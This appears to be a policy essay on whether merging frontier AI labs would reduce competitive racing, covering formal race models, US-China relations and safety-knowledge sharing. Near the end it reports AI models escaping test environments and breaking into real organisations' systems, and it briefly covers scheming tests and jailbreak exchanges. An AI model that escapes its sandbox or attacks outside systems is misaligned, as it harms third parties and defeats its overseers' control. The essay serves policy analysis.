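Most plans for merging the leading labs assume that a lab with no domestic rival would take more care. Economists and philosophers have examined this assumption with formal models in which each developer weighs safety against speed, given its rivals' choices. Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### The race model

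Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so adding a unit of safety lowers a team's score as much as losing a unit of capability. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.

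Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the front-runner has a lead of D over the next team. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the next team can accept defeat, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it. It can also undercut the front-runner by taking fewer precautions. Because it starts D behind, it needs a safety level just below s − D to win, and its expected payoff is then about s − D. Undercutting pays if

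s − D > s × (1 − e), or, rearranged, s > D/e.

The front-runner can therefore maintain a safety level of at most D/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.1 and a rival whose enmity is 0.5, the maximum is 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. With no lead, the maximum is zero. The formula uses the follower's enmity because the follower decides whether to undercut.

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random between zero and a ceiling, μ. A high ceiling means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If capabilities are public and μ is below e, the average risk of disaster with n teams is

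1 − μ / (e × (n + 1)).

With μ at 0.5 and enmity at 1, the risk is 83 percent for two teams and 92 percent for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. This does not hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

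Information about capabilities also tends to increase the danger. If the two teams in this example knew nobody's capability, including their own, the risk would be 75 percent instead of 83 percent. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and without that information it has no particular reason to.

The paper recommends encouraging groups to merge as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. It also suggests lowering enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, so that they build safer AIs.

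### What a merger changes in the model

The following example, which is not from the paper, extends the model by giving the rivals different enmities. Its numbers are illustrative. The leading lab has a capability of 1.0. A domestic rival has a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.4, and a foreign rival has 0.7 and 0.8.

The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The foreign rival limits it to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so the lower, domestic limit applies. If the two domestic labs merge, only the foreign limit remains.

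| Situation | Lead over the rival that sets the limit | That rival's enmity | Highest safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 0.1 (domestic) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Merger | 0.3 (foreign) | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Merger, and pooling adds 0.1 to capability | 0.4 (foreign) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merger, but theft cuts the lead to 0.2 | 0.2 (foreign) | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

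The merger helps in this example because the domestic rival limited the leader's safety more than the foreign lab did. If the foreign lab's capability were above 0.8, it would already keep the leader's safety below 0.25, and a domestic merger would change nothing unless it also made the merged lab more capable. Theft, or a foreign government speeding up its own lab in response, could eliminate the gain.

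The domestic labs could get the same benefit without merging. If the domestic rival's enmity fell from 0.4 to about 0.27, it would allow safety of 0.375, and the foreign lab would again set the limit. Enmity might fall if each lab owned part of the other, or if the winner had promised to share its profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study such a promise.

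Sharing technology is riskier. It might make the labs friendlier, but it would also bring the weaker one closer to the leader. If the domestic rival caught up completely and kept competing, the leader would have no room for safety precautions if the rival had any enmity at all. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a related danger among states. When competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

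### Races with more than one winner

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the highest score always wins. In real markets, a company that is slightly behind can still do well. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

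*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes winning a matter of probability. Suppose two equally capable countries would each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both paused. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to

1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − s)/σ)),

where s is the safety level of the country that races and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. The paper sets s at 0.85. With σ at 0.1, racing raises the chance of winning to 82 percent, but with σ at 0.5 it raises it to only 57 percent. Cutting safety buys less when luck matters more, and a merger that removed the reason to cut safety would then achieve less too.

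In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) still assume that exactly one of two countries develops AGI, although the other gets some benefit from it. They criticise the model by Armstrong and colleagues for leaving out what motivates developers to invest. A lab's reason to hurry depends on what it expects to earn, and so far several labs have earned large revenues at the same time.

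### When every lab's research is dangerous

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that danger builds up month by month and that any lab's research could cause a catastrophe that harms all of them. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of becoming the market leader but bears only part of the danger it adds.

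Gan calculated how fast labs would move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. He compared races between different numbers of labs with a common rule that holds every lab to the pace that maximises their total expected value.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
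|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if waiting reduces the accumulated danger by a minimum amount, which for each of N labs is

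N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If there are three labs and r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half, the minimum is about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule it is only 0.25 percent, because the industry wins the prize however fast it moves.

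A single merged lab with no outside rival should choose the same pace as under the common rule, since it would win at any speed and bear the industry's entire loss from a catastrophe. Merging three labs into two would give about a third of the benefit of merging them into one. The last row is probably closer to what a merged American lab would face if a foreign lab were about a year behind. It could wait only about a year, and the risk would still be 47 percent.

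The exact percentages are not very reliable. Gan took the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. When he assumed a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule reduced it to 3.8 percent. The model also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so nothing in it forces a lab to keep improving its products. A real lab that nearly stopped capability research for more than five years would struggle to pay for its data centres.

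Gan also argues that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule. This appears to contradict the 2013 model, in which perfectly matched labs race with no precautions because either can still win by cutting safety. Gan's labs cannot get ahead because whatever one learns, the others learn at once. If labs published late or kept some research private, some of the competition would return. Partial pooling could therefore produce closely matched labs that can still get ahead of each other, which might be worse than no pooling.

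### Fewer labs with more resources

A merger would give the remaining developer more chips and staff, and fewer rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives.

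Above a critical market size, the firms in this model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports research finding that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This favours a merger that pools computing power, though the paper's abstract says only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments".

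A merger also would not always delay the release of a new model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit, as a merged company would. Each firm can release its AI now or test it first. Competing firms may release too early because the first to enter gets a larger share of the market. But if testing reveals little and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release. A merged company would then release its AI sooner than the competitors.

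Choi and colleagues also found that premature release is more likely when rival technologies are similar. This is a problem for plans to pool only pre-training, because companies that built their products on the same base model would have similar technologies and would still compete to release first. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which a developer could not do with an AI that had escaped its control.

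### Restraint without a merger

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real labs can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above the threshold.

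The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. At intermediate danger, two firms that start tied at the threshold might race or might pace themselves, meaning they deliberately limit their speed. Each will pace itself if it expects the other to.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Pacing can last if the effective danger is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing can last if it is at most (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, both outcomes are possible when the effective danger is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, both firms would be better off pacing. A merger would be one way to bring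 that about, but a credible agreement might be enough.

Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues earlier found that a race is safer when teams know less. In their model, teams can use information only to judge how much safety to give up, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to catch cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits frontier labs better, since these labs often have internal models that outsiders cannot see.

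Both models also take the cost or progress of safety as given. So does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which every player learns to make AI safe at the same fixed rate. These models would understate the benefits of a merger if it put all the labs' safety researchers on the same problems and they made faster progress, and overstate the benefits if the merged lab became slow and bureaucratic.

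### Rivalry inside a merged project

The models treat a merged lab as a single decision-maker, but a real one would bring together thousands of people who had recently worked for competitors.

Computing power would be the most obvious thing to fight over. The largest training runs would use much of the project's supply, so few teams could have one at a time. If managers gave the next run to whichever team showed the best results first, a team that spent an extra month on testing might lose its turn. Researchers would also want credit for the model the project finally used. Several chief executives would compete for one job, and each could strengthen their claim by getting their old lab's approach adopted.

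Ownership could preserve these loyalties. The companies in Japan's VLSI project continued to evaluate the researchers they had lent, so the researchers had reason to look after their employers' interests. Staff in a joint venture that the old labs still owned would have similar reason to favor their old labs. They would have less reason to do so after a full merger with a single class of shares, because everyone would profit from any team's success.

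The race model illustrates why this might not be enough. Teams that share everything they know will be friendlier than rival companies, but also more evenly matched. Suppose two teams inside the project have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.95, and the enmity between them is only 0.2, since the losers would keep their salaries and shares. The leading team can maintain a safety level of 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, the same as the leading lab could before the merger.

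Unlike separate companies, a merged project has a director, who can require each team to pass the same tests before it gets more chips, or divide the work so that they don't build competing models. Nobody has that authority over separate companies unless the state takes it. But a director under pressure to deliver might encourage the rivalry, as American officials did when they set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos.

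There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such a contest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

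The experiment did not confirm the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose the unsafe option about equally often, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just chosen it.

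The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings and had no manager who could stop them. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that teams will copy the shortcuts they see each other take, and that raising the penalty may not be enough to prevent this.

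### How competition might raise safety

Ending competition could also remove some pressure to be careful. Forethought traces that pressure to customers, reputation and rivals' scrutiny.

The argument from customers is convincing for faults that customers notice. A business will not keep using an AI agent that deletes its files. But a model might behave well in everyday work and still be dangerous in rare situations where it could gain a lot by disobeying, and customers would have no reason to leave until it was too late. They may also prefer a model that sometimes lies if it is much more capable than an honest one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, hard to trace or fall on third parties.

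Reputation gives labs more reason to publish some research than other research. A lab can easily publish a study of how models might deceive people. It has less reason to publish a method that makes its best model more reliable, because competitors would use it. Rivals' scrutiny is also limited, because they can test only the models they can access, and the most dangerous ones may never be shared outside the lab that built them.

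A careful lab could also influence the others by example. If it showed that ordinary training produces models that seek power, or found a practical way to prevent this, its rivals and the government would have less excuse for inaction. Having several labs makes finding a solution more likely. If each of three labs independently had a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 49 percent. But more labs also raise the chance that at least one causes a disaster. Whether more labs are better depends on whether a good method spreads before someone makes a fatal mistake, and labs that guard their secrets will spread it slowly.

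Forethought's best argument is that governments could regulate separate labs, so the alternative to a merger need not be an uncontrolled race. It therefore thought a merger might reduce racing among Western labs only slightly.

Gan's results suggest that such regulation would need to cover speed. When he required all three labs to raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raised the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking computing power from their customers. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed to the safety requirement lowered it to 4 percent.

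## Racing against countries outside the pool

An American merger would leave foreign labs free to compete, and their governments would have to decide how to respond. China matters most because its labs are the closest to the American ones in capability. Its officials' reaction would depend more on what they thought the merger was for than on the merger itself.

### How China might respond

Chinese officials would know about a merger before it happened, because Congress would have to vote on the law and the funding. Satellites could also photograph any new data centres. The officials would find it much harder to learn how capable the project's models were. Separate labs reveal a lot about their progress each time they release a product, but a government project might release nothing for a year.

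The project's purpose would also be unclear. Washington could say that it wanted more time for safety testing, but the same project could build military AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who was ahead, and each might plan for the worst. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself alarm another, which responds in kind.

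In Forethought's note on a merger, Tom and Rose suggest that China might speed up its own work, merge its own labs, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. It could also try sabotage or negotiation.

| China's response | Effect on the American lead | Main obstacle for China |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on its labs | Shrinks it gradually | Too few advanced chips |
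| Merge its own labs | Uncertain, since a merger could disrupt Chinese work too | Loss of the rivalry that helped its labs catch up |
| Steal weights or algorithms | Could remove most of it at once | The project's security, and the chips needed to use what it stole |
| Sabotage the project | Shrinks it for as long as repairs take | Retaliation |
| Blockade Taiwan | Probably shrinks it slowly, as the project runs short of new chips | War, and the loss of Taiwanese chips for China |
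| Negotiate | Could freeze it or make it matter less | Neither side can easily check the other |

### The argument from a longer lead

People who favour a merger on safety grounds expect it to calm the international race. The American labs would combine their computing power, develop AI faster and get further ahead of China. They could then slow down when their models became dangerous. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A project ten months ahead could spend four months on testing and still be in front. A longer lead also allows more safety in the race model.

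The best Chinese models currently trail the best American ones by some months, but such a gap can shrink quickly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in the thirteen months ending in early 2025. These percentages cannot be converted into months, and the comparison leaves out models that the labs have not released. But if ideas and methods spread this fast, a merged project would have to stop leaks as well as work faster.

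A pooled project might not work faster for some time. Engineers would have to make three labs' software work together, and managers would have to decide whose research to continue. The companies in Japan's VLSI project argued for about a year over research topics alone. Three labs with equal clusters could together carry out a training run three times as large as any of them could alone, but the government could get this gain only once by merging them.

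Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is a more encouraging example. Google combined the two AI laboratories in April 2023 and released Gemini, their first joint flagship model, that December. However, Google already owned both laboratories, so it did not need to settle disputes between rival shareholders.

To see how much the disruption could matter, suppose that the American labs are six months ahead and that a merger halves their pace for six months. From then on, the merged project works 25 percent faster than the separate labs did. The lead is measured in months of progress at the original pace.

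| China's pace after the merger | American lead after six months | When the lead is back to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 18 months after the merger |
| 10 percent faster | 2.4 months | 30 months after the merger |
| 25 percent faster | 1.5 months | Never |

These numbers are invented, and a smoother merger would produce better ones. But they illustrate how even a successful merger could reduce the lead for a year or more. If AGI arrived during that time, the merged project would have less room for caution than the separate labs would have had.

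Tom and Rose think racing with China would probably intensify after a merger, though they are very unsure. They could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the American merger went surprisingly well.

### Whether a government would spend its lead

Tom and Rose warn that slowing down could be politically harder after a merger, even with a longer lead, because the project would have strengthened the belief that the country was in a race.

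American leaders already cite competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said people who wanted to slow AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He added that "we're going to keep it that way", treating the lead as something to protect, whereas advocates of a merger would use up a large lead. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium or heavy regulation would mean "we'll lose the race to China".

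The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent either, because it did not slow down when the German threat faded. Hastings-Woodhouse's mandatory checkpoints would help only if the government were willing to keep them.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They think two payoffs are overstated in the usual argument that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If both countries race, they raise the risk of war and of losing control of AI. If only one races, a small lead may not let it dominate anyone, and the other can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

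| A country's own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

After these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would prefer to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

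How much more likely can be worked out from the table, although they intended the numbers only as a ranking. Let p be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and q the chance that it races if the country races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3 − 2q, so holding back is better when

q > 1.5 × p.

If China had a 40 percent chance of racing anyway, the United States should hold back only if an American race would raise that chance above 60 percent. If China's chance of racing anyway were more than two-thirds, the United States should not hold back, however much an American race would raise that chance. But if a race between the two countries is worse for a country than losing to its rival, it should hold back even if its rival does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility, since human extinction could be worse than domination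 by a rival.

Much therefore depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues think it is not, at least judging by what its government says and does in public. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They warn that if the United States races, China might overtake it, the rivalry might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of AI. Rendall's co-authors are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the paper does not independently support their earlier argument.

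The evidence about China's intentions is limited, because public statements would not reveal a secret programme, but this evidence is still a serious problem for the case for a merger. If China is not racing, a merger that Washington presented as a way to win could start the race it was meant to calm. A merger with a public limit on training runs would be less provocative, particularly if foreign inspectors could check the limit.

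### Would a national project invite sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would not wait for such a project to succeed. They expect a state that fears domination by a rival's AI to disable the rival's project, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and striking data centres with missiles only as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power expected such an attack, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

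A merger would make American AI development more vulnerable to attack in one respect. An attacker now has to disrupt several companies to stop American progress, but after a merger might need to disrupt only one organisation. The merged project could reduce this risk by spreading its computing power across many sites.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. If a project's defences became good enough to stop hackers, its rivals could threaten only missile strikes. Rivals might also misjudge what was happening inside a data centre and attack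 the wrong one. And sabotage would only delay AI, since researchers would keep improving algorithms and chips until developers no longer needed such large clusters.

These are good reasons not to rely on MAIM to keep the peace, but they are weaker as a reply to the warning that a national project invites attack. A government might attempt sabotage even if it expected to gain only a few months, and a failed cyberattack could still start a crisis. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might take such risks if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

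### If rival countries joined the same project

The United States and China would have less reason to race if they developed frontier AI together. Forethought's proposed international project would let China buy in later, and Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to give an international body a monopoly on advanced AI research. These proposals resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Americans wanted inspections to begin before they gave up their bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the negotiations failed. An AI project could fail over the same question if neither country would stop its national work first.

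Each country would need to verify that the other was not training a frontier model elsewhere. Inspectors could count chips and monitor data centres' electricity use, but verification would become harder as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. A government could hide a cluster of that size much more easily.

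The project would also have internal problems. Each country would want proof that nobody had copied the weights and that the shared model contained no hidden instructions to favour the other side. Developers cannot yet reliably rule out such instructions. Inspectors also could not prevent researchers from using at home what they had learned on the project.

Detecting violations would not be enough to deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that enforcement would have to be very strong, because even a small violation could bring a large advantage, and they find few concrete proposals for how to enforce an agreement. Economic sanctions are the obvious option, but a country that expected AGI to make it dominant might commit a violation despite them.

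### US-China talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officials have been discussing much smaller steps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House later that week, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November.

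Trump nevertheless rejected closer cooperation with China. On 26 September he said of combining the two countries' efforts, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", as Al Jazeera reported. Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported this refusal on 2 October, along with a voluntary accord on concerns about AI that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed. Trump was therefore more open to cooperation at home than with China.

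The official talks continued anyway. In November, Bessent said that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

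Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

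A warning channel could be valuable if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise assume the attack was deliberate. The channel would not slow AI development in either country. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes bold joint action hard.

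China is also seeking partners elsewhere. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them major Western democracies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports. An American-led project that withheld its models from such countries would give them more reason to work with Beijing.

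## Sharing safety and capability knowledge

The exchange that Bessent described in November covers testing methods and warnings of serious incidents. A government could make its own labs share far more, even finished models. The effect on safety would depend on what they shared.

### Five kinds of knowledge

A government could make labs share incident reports, which describe what a model did wrong and how it happened. It could also make them share alignment methods, which are ways to make a model act as its developers intend, and dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. Requirements could extend to the labs' training techniques and model weights.

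| What labs share | Who gains | Who loses | Does it speed up capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Labs that might make the same mistake, and the people they would harm | The lab that reports | Very little |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Governments, and labs with weaker tests | The lab, if the results reveal its lead; everyone, if attackers read them | Somewhat, by telling rivals what is possible |
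| Alignment methods | All labs and their customers | The lab that paid for the research | Often |
| Training techniques | Labs that are behind | The front-runner | Yes, directly |
| Weights | Rivals with enough chips, and researchers who study how models work inside | The owner | Yes, at once |

Felstead expects sharing alignment methods to spare labs redundant work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. But a model that does what people want is also a better product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down, by training it on people's judgements of which of two outputs was better. Five years later, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, which intensified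 the race.

Sharing an alignment method gains time for safety if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up dangerous capabilities. For example, a method that saves four months of safety work and brings the next dangerous model one month closer is worth sharing. Nobody can accurately measure these effects in advance, and a lab that wants to keep a method private can exaggerate how much sharing it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

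A model's weights are the most valuable thing a lab could give to safety researchers, because they would let researchers examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. But each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

### Why labs share too little

Suppose that five labs have each found one flaw that the others don't know about. In this invented example, publishing a flaw costs a lab $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and saves each of the other four $10 million. If all five publish, each comes out $20 million ahead. But a lab that keeps quiet while the others publish gains $40 million, so each is tempted to keep quiet, and they may all gain nothing. Publishing would also spare the public some accidents, but the public has no say in the decision. A rule requiring every lab to publish would remove the temptation, provided that officials could tell who was complying.

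Disclosing a safety incident can expose a developer to criticism and demands for more detail. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes the complaints that followed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for another AI company, wanted a detailed transcript, and a security firm listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not disclosed. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised to release a technical report after finishing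 its review.

It now faces a class action over the attack, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Any frank account of what went wrong could help the plaintiffs, so a lab's lawyers will usually advise it to publish less and later. Antitrust law gives them a second reason for caution when the audience is a competitor.

### What the labs already exchange

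The main standing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a trade organisation that four companies announced in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share three types of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese lab.

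Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or to create training data that closes a known safety gap. This limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who learns how a rival's model fails also learns something about how the rival trained it, and she still has that knowledge when she returns to other work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The exchanges also helped the Forum develop test data for questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The *Progress Update* says the exchanges improved members' models but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies hold back. The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers. Separately, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want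 to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The cross-lab test of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

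| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up |
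| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting |

The comparison between Claude and OpenAI's models is rough. In one test of conflicting instructions, people had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude may have done well partly because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. In a jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

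Anthropic in turn tested OpenAI's models and found that the reasoning models performed well, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI said these results mostly matched its existing research priorities. It found the less familiar scenarios useful, including some that tested whether a model would report wrongdoing.

The labs gave up little by testing each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that they tested only models already released, possibly because they feared regulators would object to anything more. Any customer could have run many of the same tests. A government that ordered cross-testing would add the most by including unreleased models, which may be more dangerous and which rivals cannot otherwise examine.

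### How one disclosure exposed other incidents

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Willison (2026). A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth case, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

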